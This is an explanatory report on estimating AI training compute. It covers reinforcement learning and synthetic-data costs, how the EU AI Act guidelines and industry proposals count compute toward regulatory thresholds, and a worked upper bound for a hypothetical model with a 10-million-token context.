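The leading developers' computing capacity can't grow faster than the world's forever. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and grow 4x a year while the world grows 3x, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. For them to keep growing at 4x a year after that, chip production would have to speed up as well. Epoch AI calculates that annual investment would have to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

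## Which computation counts as training

Correct calculations of a model's training compute can give different totals because analysts count different work. Some may count only pre-training, the long main phase. Others may also include post-training, experiments before the final run, or the computation used to generate training text with other models.

Whether an estimate counted only pre-training or all stages of training used to make little difference. Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter estimate that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of all training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers have since put much more computation into later stages, especially reinforcement learning.

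### What reinforcement learning costs

In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores a model's answers, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers takes computation that pre-training doesn't need.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derive the cost for a common method called GRPO. It samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's score with the others in the group. For a model with N active parameters, each token goes through three steps:

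| Step | What happens | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | The model writes the token in a forward pass | 2N |
| Checking against a reference model | A fixed copy of the model calculates how likely it would have been to write the same token, so that the program can limit how far the trained model drifts from it | 2N |
| Learning | A forward and a backward pass, as in pre-training | 6N |

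If T is the number of tokens in all the answers, counting the problem again for each answer, then

reinforcement learning compute = (2N + 2N + 6N) × T = 10NT

Some developers use no reference model, which lowers the computation to 8NT. Reinforcement learning therefore takes between a third and two thirds more computation per token than pre-training.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0e24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The model then writes 40 answers to each of 3 million problems, at 10,000 tokens per answer:

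3e6 × 40 × 10,000 = 1.2e12 tokens

10 × 100e9 × 1.2e12 = 1.2e24 FLOP

The total is 1.02e25 FLOP, and reinforcement learning accounts for about 12% of it. An analyst who applied the 6ND rule to the reinforcement learning tokens as well would leave out the first two steps and get 9.7e24 FLOP, just below the European Union's threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

The formula omits the computation needed to score the answers. Shen and colleagues needed almost none, because their program only had to compare chess moves with a known solution. If a separate reward model with M parameters scores every answer, it adds about 2M FLOP per token, so a reward model as large as the trained model raises the total to 12NT. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) therefore divides the compute into generation, learning and scoring.

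The formula also assumes that the model learns from every answer it generates. If training uses no reference model and the model learns from only a quarter of its answers, the average computation per generated token is 2N + 6N/4 = 3.5N, more than half of which is for generation. An estimate that counts only the answers used for learning would be 43% too low.

Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of chip time than of computation because chips generate text inefficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training but only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, pre-training the model in the example would take 10.1 million H100-hours and reinforcement learning 2.7 million. Reinforcement learning would therefore account for 21% of the chip time, compared with 12% of the computation.

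### How large the share has become

Few developers have published enough information for others to work out how much of their training compute went to these later stages. The figures below are hard to compare because some cover all post-training and others only reinforcement learning, and they use different units.

| Model | Later training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% of chip-hours | What remains after subtracting the two earlier stages from DeepSeek's total |
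| o1 (2024) | probably under 10% of pre-training compute | Epoch AI's guess, which assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | about 20% of pre-training compute | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | about 16% of the running time | Nine of 56 days, including repeated stages |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | over 100% of pre-training compute | The developer's statement, reported secondhand |

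The estimate for R1-Zero may be too high. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3's base model, so a fifth of the pre-training compute would be about 6.6e23 FLOP, enough for 1.8 trillion tokens at 10N FLOP per token. Epoch AI cites 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. If answers averaged 10,000 tokens, each step would have needed about 22,000 answers, more than ten times as many as in the chess experiments.

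*Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026), a post on a marketing blog, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. If the base model was small, this might not have taken much compute in absolute terms, so the ratio may not apply to the largest models.

The evidence for those mostly concerns the direction of change. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that the leading laboratories were concentrating on increasing compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. That growth can't have lasted long. If reinforcement learning started at 10% of pre-training compute, one more tenfold increase would make the two equal, and another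 year at the same rate would bring reinforcement learning to 250 to 10,000 times the compute of pre-training. No developer's supply of chips grows nearly that fast. In a later article, Epoch AI calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin and says developers probably now get more out of the same compute.

Chess experiments suggest why reinforcement learning's share of training compute might rise with the total budget. Shen and colleagues trained small language models on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, and looked for the best division of compute between the two stages at each budget. In a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, it was better to use more of the compute for pre-training, but additional pre-training brought less and less improvement. These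 percentages are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

An analyst who knows only the pre-training compute of a 2026 model should allow for a total about twice as high. This difference of 0.3 orders of magnitude is smaller than the margin of error in most outside estimates, but it is enough to move many models across a legal threshold.

### Text and training signals from other models

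Developers can also train a model on text that another model generated. If the generating model has M active parameters and the trained model has N, generating a token takes about 2M FLOP and training on it once takes about 6N. Generation therefore takes M/(3N) times as much computation as training, and the two are equal when M = 3N. If the developer keeps only the best tenth of the text, generation takes ten times as much computation for each token used.

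Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters learns from 1 trillion tokens that a model with 100 billion active parameters wrote:

| Computation included | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 6 × 10e9 × 1e12 | 6.0e22 |
| Also writing the text the developer kept | + 2 × 100e9 × 1e12 | 2.6e23 |
| Also writing nine times as much text that it discarded | + 2 × 100e9 × 9e12 | 2.1e24 |

All three totals are correct, although the largest is 34 times the smallest. In practice, generating synthetic data usually takes a smaller share of the computation, because people still write most training text. Epoch AI reports that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, and describes this as a relatively extreme case.

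Distillation uses computation to train the larger teacher model, run it on the student's data, and train the smaller student model. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Including the teacher's training would raise DistilBERT's total more than thirtyfold. But if a developer distils ten students from one teacher, adding all of the teacher's training compute to each student's total would count the same computation ten times.

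### What the European Union counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a threshold below the AI Act's 1e25 FLOP. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 1e23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. This threshold is only an indication, so a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if it took 1e24 FLOP to train.

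The Commission defines training compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 1e23 FLOP threshold, a developer counts only the computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For the 1e25 FLOP threshold, the developer counts the cumulative total, which generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The small model in the table above is below both thresholds, with 6.0e22 FLOP counted toward the lower one and 2.1e24 FLOP toward the higher one.

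The cumulative total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute used to write all 100 counts. If a developer merges several models or starts from an existing one, the compute used to train those models counts too.

Developers may leave out:

- writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible
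- evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something
- training the teacher model in distillation
- training reward models and other auxiliary models
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory

The exemption for reward models covers training them, but running them to score answers still seems to count, since it contributes to the model's capabilities. Under the exemption for public data, the cumulative total would fall from 2.1e24 to 6.0e22 FLOP if the developer in the example published its synthetic text, including the discarded part, even though the model would be the same.

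The Commission's annex gives two calculation methods, the hardware formula and a count of operations from the model's design. For the count, it offers the 6ND rule for "large" dense models, which a footnote defines as models whose parameters far outnumber one twelfth of the input tokens. This definition is wrong because it should compare one twelfth of the input tokens with the model's width, not its parameter count. A model with 1.3 billion parameters and a width of 2,048 easily meets the Commission's condition even with million-token inputs, but attention would take about 40 times as much computation as the parameters.

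One of the examples behind the 1e23 threshold also looks wrong. For an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, the Commission multiplies 370,000 H100-hours by an assumed utilization of 50% and gets 6.5e23 FLOP. To use that much computation, the model would have had to process about 110 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. Its utilization was probably much lower than 50%. The other seven models range from 7.5e22 to 3.7e23 FLOP, so 1e23 is still a reasonable round number without this example.

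Developers have to estimate the cumulative total before pre-training starts and keep track of it afterwards. The European Commission treats everything a developer later does to its model as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. The model in the first example would have 9.0e24 FLOP after pre-training and would pass the threshold only during reinforcement learning. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that trains an existing model further takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The reinforcement learning in the example uses 13% of the original compute, so another company could do it without taking on those duties.

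The European Union amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk AI systems. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and does not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In May 2026, the European Commission's website still listed only the July 2025 guidelines. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, dates those guidelines to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the Commission published them. That date may be a mistake rather than a sign of a new edition.

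The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they set out how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Industry's rules and a stricter proposal

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published its own recommendations in *Measuring Training Compute* (2024). Like the Commission, the Forum counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, and doesn't count recomputed operations. It also leaves out versions of a model that the developer discards. If separately trained models work together in a product, such as a chat model and a safety filter, each has its own total.

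The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, while the Commission allows a 30% margin. The Forum's limit would sometimes exclude the 6ND rule, since Nvidia's count for Llama 3.1 405B is 9% higher than the rule's estimate.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that the Forum's exclusions would let developers move much of their work into categories that don't count. They want developers to count all the computation a project uses, including computation for teacher models, discarded versions and recomputation. They would mainly exempt resources that others have made freely available and work done only to reduce risks to society. They also suggest counting anything the same developer released openly in the six months or so before the project began, which would close the gap in the Commission's rule on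 public data.

Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the R1 model that served as its teacher. They conclude that the true cost was much greater. Counting R1 alone may not raise the cost that much, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model. If the additional reinforcement learning took a fifth of the pre-training compute, as Epoch AI estimated for R1-Zero, it would add about 20%. Experiments and discarded versions could add much more, but DeepSeek hasn't published figures for them.

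The table below applies the three sets of rules to the model with 100 billion active parameters. All amounts after the first two rows are invented.

| Computation | 1e24 FLOP | European Commission, cumulative total | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic data | 1.0 | Yes | No specific rule | Yes |
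| Training a reward model | 0.3 | No | No specific rule | Yes |
| Training a teacher model | 10.0 | No | No specific rule | Yes |
| Discarded versions | 4.0 | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Recomputed operations | 2.0 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **11.2** | **10.2, without the items that have no rule** | **27.5** |

An outsider who knew only the model's size and pre-training data would estimate 9.0e24 FLOP and conclude that the model was below the European threshold. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data, so its method would give 10.2e24 FLOP. Its published figures can therefore be lower than the totals developers must report to the Commission.

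The case for counting discarded versions is stronger than for counting recomputation. A developer that trains five versions and releases the best has used the other four to get a better model, much as it would by selecting the best ten of 100 synthetic samples. Recomputation only reproduces results that the chip has already calculated. But a project's full compute is hard to define, because developers use the same research for many models. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear and propose that developers submit itemised reports, which auditors can check.

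### Is the total still worth measuring?

Even a complete total of training compute may be a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI and its co-authors compare GPT-4o with o1 at its highest reasoning setting. o1's extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but the score on the GPQA Diamond science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest level of a mathematics test rose from 50% to 95%. They argue that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. But some of the improvement came from letting o1 reason for longer when it answers, so the extra training doesn't account for all of it.

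They add that most totals leave out some important uses of compute. For example, OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for their system's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Tools such as web search or a coding environment also make a model more capable after training without adding to the total.

Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that pre-training compute has become less closely linked to capability, but they still consider training compute the best measure available before a model's release, because developers can estimate it early and outsiders can check it. The Frontier Model Forum sees training compute as a proxy to use until better measures are ready, and as one of several possible triggers for testing a model directly. On this view, a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve closer examination.

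The chess experiments lend this some support. Shen and colleagues could predict a model's performance after reinforcement learning from its prediction error after pre-training. Models with more pre-training also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and the same was true of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. If this holds for much larger models, the most capable reasoning models will still need a lot of computation for pre-training, and a threshold will cover them. It may not cover a distilled model, because the large computation went into training its teacher model.

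European law has remedies for when the 1e25 FLOP threshold misclassifies a model. If a model passes the threshold without being among the most advanced, its developer can try to prove this to the Commission, though the duties continue to apply in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a highly capable model that stays below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Someone must first notice that the model is highly capable, which the total computation doesn't show.

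More models also pass the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list already had 33 models, more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want the threshold to identify. The Commission has the power to change the threshold.

Casper and colleagues would add a separate threshold for cost. Paying people to write training data, instead of generating it with models, saves a lot of computation but costs more, so a developer would find it harder to stay below both limits. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* proposes that papers on reinforcement learning report total computation and how it was divided among model size, generation, learning and scoring. In its experiments with Qwen2.5 models, the best division depended on the model's size, the budget, the scoring system and the ability being tested. A regulator therefore couldn't correct the total by giving each FLOP of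 reinforcement learning a fixed extra weight.

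## A full worked bound for a hypothetical model

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much compute it would take to train a model that reads 10 million tokens (about 77 novels) at once and writes long reports on them. The model doesn't exist, so its size, training data and chips are unknown.

### The size-ratio estimate

The quickest method takes GPT-3 as the reference model. The forecaster doesn't know how long the reports will be, so she uses the context length as the measure of both input and output. Each is 10,000,000 / 2,048 ≈ 4,883 times GPT-3's, which gives

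3.14e23 × 4,883² ≈ 7.5e30 FLOP

By Epoch AI's count, the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 could perform 2.0e29 FLOP in a year at 40% utilization, so this run would occupy all of them for 37 years. Even the loosest world ceiling, 2e30 FLOP, is just over a quarter of the estimate, so the model looks impossible to train.

But the same calculation gives far too high a figure for existing models. For a context of a million tokens, it gives 7.5e28 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts a million tokens and was trained on sequences up to that length, yet its parameter count and number of training tokens imply only about 1e25 FLOP.

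Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Scout, a model with a nominal context of 10 million tokens. The model card on Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists 17 billion active parameters and about 40 trillion training tokens. The 6ND rule gives 4.1e24 FLOP, nearly two million times less than the size-ratio estimate.

Scout doesn't show that 4e24 FLOP is enough, though. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary with almost the same title as Meta's announcement, lists length generalization (handling inputs longer than those used in training) among the techniques behind the long context. AgentWiki, a weak source, puts the training length at 256,000 tokens. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, early users reported that performance began to decline at 32,000 tokens. The hypothetical model must make real use of its whole input, so the estimate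 below assumes that some of its training sequences are 10 million tokens long.

Most of the 7.5e30 comes from letting the number of training tokens grow with the input length. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023) finds that, with the number of tokens fixed, training a GPT-3-sized model on sequences 3,072 times as long (about 12.6 million tokens instead of 4,096) takes 162.6 times as much compute. Developers keep the token count fixed when they lengthen sequences. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the team halved the number of sequences in a batch each time it doubled the sequence length.

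Training GPT-3 on its original 300 billion tokens, but always in sequences of 10 million, would have taken 2.2e25 FLOP, or 4.3e25 if the program also computed the masked positions. The size-ratio estimate is at least 170,000 times too high for that model. A model that reads 10 million tokens well would probably have to be larger than GPT-3 and learn from more data, so the next step is to choose a model size and an amount of data.

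### Three cases for parameters and tokens

The first assumption is that the model is a Transformer whose training compute, apart from attention, follows the 6ND rule. The output needs no separate multiplier because the reports add little to D. Even 50,000 words are only about 65,000 tokens, less than 1% of the input.

The second assumption is a range for size and data:

| Case | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND |
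|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1e11 | 1e13 | 6e24 FLOP |
| Middle | 1e12 | 3e13 | 1.8e26 FLOP |
| Large | 1e13 | 1e14 | 6e27 FLOP |

The small case has twice the active parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the large case has 25 times those of Llama 3.1 405B. The middle case is close to the best split between parameters and tokens for a dense model, based on Meta's research. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens as the best split for 3.8e25 FLOP, and the best number of tokens grows as compute to the power 0.53. Extending this to 1.8e26 FLOP gives about 0.8 trillion parameters and 38 trillion tokens.

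### Adding attention

To add attention, the forecaster needs the model's width. The third assumption is 128 layers, close to the 126 of Llama 3.1 405B and about twice the 61 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For a given number of parameters, more layers make a model narrower, which raises the share of attention, so a high number is the cautious choice for an upper bound. With 12d² parameters in each layer,

d = √(N / (12 × 128))

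The fourth assumption is full attention in every layer, with heads that together are as wide as the model. Attention then adds n/(12d) to the cost of the parameters, where n is the training length, or twice that with masked positions. If a share f of the training tokens is in full-length sequences, the total is

training compute = 6ND × (1 + f × n / 12d)

For the middle case, d is about 25,500 and n/(12d) is 32.7. Training at full length throughout (f = 1) therefore takes 33.7 times the compute given by the 6ND rule.

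| Case | Width | n / 12d | Full length throughout | Full length for the last 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8,070 | 103 | 6.3e26 FLOP | 3.7e25 FLOP |
| Middle | 25,500 | 32.7 | 6.1e27 FLOP | 4.7e26 FLOP |
| Large | 80,700 | 10.3 | 6.8e28 FLOP | 9.1e27 FLOP |

The last column omits the computation for attention in the shorter sequences. At 8,192 tokens, attention would add less than a tenth to the computation for the parameters.

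Attention accounts for a smaller share of the computation in the larger cases because, with a fixed number of layers, it grows only with the square root of the parameter count. In the small case, the 6ND rule gives an estimate below the European Union's legal threshold of 1e25 FLOP, but including attention with 5% of the tokens at full length raises the estimate well above it.

A share of 5% is about what Meta used for all the longer sequences of Llama 3.1 405B, and it is higher than the share for some newer models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes training on 18.1 trillion tokens, of which 240 billion (1.3%) were in sequences of the maximum length, 262,144 tokens. The developers halved that length to save computation in a later stage, which taught the model to reason.

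Training at full length throughout is unrealistic, partly because so few texts are long enough. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a training collection of 134,740 long documents, which total 18.9 billion tokens and average 140,000 each. The collection had no parliamentary records longer than 256,000 tokens and no discussions longer than 512,000. Even in the small case, 5% of the training data is 500 billion tokens, 26 times the size of that collection.

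A developer could fill each sequence with synthetic tasks or several documents, but masking attention between the documents would reduce the computation needed. *Apertus 1.5* reports that, with such a mask, training at 131,072 tokens took about as much computation as training at 65,536 had for the previous version. The column for full length throughout is therefore useful mainly as an upper bound.

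### Against the ceilings

The table compares each result with the capacity of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the fleet's size implies that it could perform about 4.5e25 FLOP a day at 30% utilization. The costs assume $2 per H100-hour.

| Calculation | Training compute | Time on OpenAI's whole fleet | Rental cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, last 5% | 3.7e25 | 20 hours | $60 million | Within reach |
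| Middle, last 5% | 4.7e26 | 11 days | $0.8 billion | Within reach |
| Small, throughout | 6.3e26 | 14 days | $1 billion | Within reach |
| Middle, throughout | 6.1e27 | 4.4 months | $10 billion | Expensive |
| Large, last 5% | 9.1e27 | 6.6 months | $15 billion | Expensive |
| Large, throughout | 6.8e28 | 4 years | $110 billion | Excluded in practice |
| Size-ratio estimate | 7.5e30 | 450 years | $12 trillion | Excluded |

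The three results within reach range from about the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B to slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A developer using a quarter of OpenAI's fleet could finish a training run of any of these sizes in two months.

The two expensive runs would occupy the fleet for more than 100 days, but each would cost less than a third of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. If OpenAI's fleet grows fourfold in 2026, the large case with 5% at full length would take about 50 days on the whole fleet at the end of the year.

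The large case at full length throughout is harder to classify. It would use about a third of the world's realistic capacity for a year, which is more than any developer had, but it falls just below OpenAI's strict one-year ceiling of 7.7e28 FLOP. If the program also computed the masked positions, the run would take 1.3e29 FLOP and exceed that ceiling.

That 1.3e29 is the upper bound on pre-training computation for this model. It holds if the model has no more than 1e13 active parameters, 1e14 training tokens and 128 layers, and if its attention takes no more computation than standard attention. The bound is nearly 60 times lower than the size-ratio estimate, and the world's chips could do that much computation within a year.

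The times in the table may be too short for the runs with the most attention. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* notes that attention reaches lower utilization than the feed-forward parts. Attention makes up more than 90% of the arithmetic in the runs that use full-length sequences throughout. Memory is less of an obstacle, because the method in that paper splits each sequence across many chips. This made room for training sequences of more than 30 million tokens, though with smaller models than any of the three cases.

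### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the middle case with 5% of the tokens at full length (4.7e26 FLOP) and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Training compute | High / low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1e11 | 1e13 | 1.1e26 to 2.7e27 | 25 |
| Training tokens | 1e13 | 1e14 | 1.6e26 to 1.6e27 | 10 |
| Kind of attention | Compressed | Full, with masked positions | 2.1e26 to 7.7e26 | 3.6 |
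| Share of tokens at full length | 1% | 10% | 2.4e26 to 7.7e26 | 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on full-length inputs | None | 100,000 attempts | 4.7e26 to 8.1e26 | 1.7 |
| Layers | 64 | 256 | 3.9e26 to 6.0e26 | 1.5 |

The number of active parameters affects the result most. The share of tokens at full length would matter almost as much if it could be anything from 1% to 100%, but long documents are scarce, so the upper part of that range is unlikely.

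The low value for attention follows DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its 128 heads of 512 numbers each are together nine times as wide as the model, so ordinary full attention would take much more computation than the formula predicts. *DeepSeek-V4* avoids this by compressing attention. About half the layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry, and the others merge every four tokens into one and select 1,024 of the resulting entries. Based on the published dimensions, this takes roughly a tenth of the arithmetic of standard full attention at very long lengths. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a simpler way to reduce computation, which uses full attention in every fourth layer and a window of 128 tokens in the rest. That would lower the middle case to 2.5e26 FLOP.

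Reinforcement learning could require a lot of computation because the model has to read the input before it can write a report. If it makes 100,000 attempts and processes 10 million tokens in each, that is 1e12 tokens. At 10 FLOP per parameter per token, multiplied by 33.7 to account for attention, this adds 3.4e26 FLOP. Attempts at the same input could share some of the reading, which would reduce the computation.

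If the ranges in the table are 90% intervals and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 9 either way. Knowing the active parameters would reduce this to 4.4, knowing the training tokens would reduce it to 6.4, and knowing both would reduce it to 2.5. The errors in parameters and tokens probably aren't independent, because developers with more compute tend to increase both. If the two errors were always in the same direction, the combined factor would be about 18, and knowing one of the two quantities would be even more useful.

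A forecaster has to estimate the active parameter count of a model that nobody has built, and the best evidence is how well existing models of known size use very long inputs. If models with 1e11 active parameters already used such inputs reliably, the forecaster could drop the large case, and with it the two largest compute estimates from the 6ND rule and the attention formula.

### A checklist for other models

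1. Decide whether the answer should be a best guess or a bound, and which computation it should include. For an upper bound, choose high values throughout.
2. Choose low, middle and high cases for active parameters and training tokens, and calculate 6ND for each. Don't scale either number by the length of the input unless there is a reason to.
3. Estimate the width from the parameters and layers, and add attention for the sequence lengths used in training. The published context length may be much longer.
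4. Check whether the output layer, reinforcement learning or synthetic data would add enough to change the conclusion.
5. Compare the results with one developer's chips and with the world's, and state the date, utilization and length of run behind each ceiling.
6. Change one assumption at a time to find out which one deserves more research.
7. Apply the same method to a real model whose compute is known. If the result is thousands of times too high, don't use the method for the hypothetical one.
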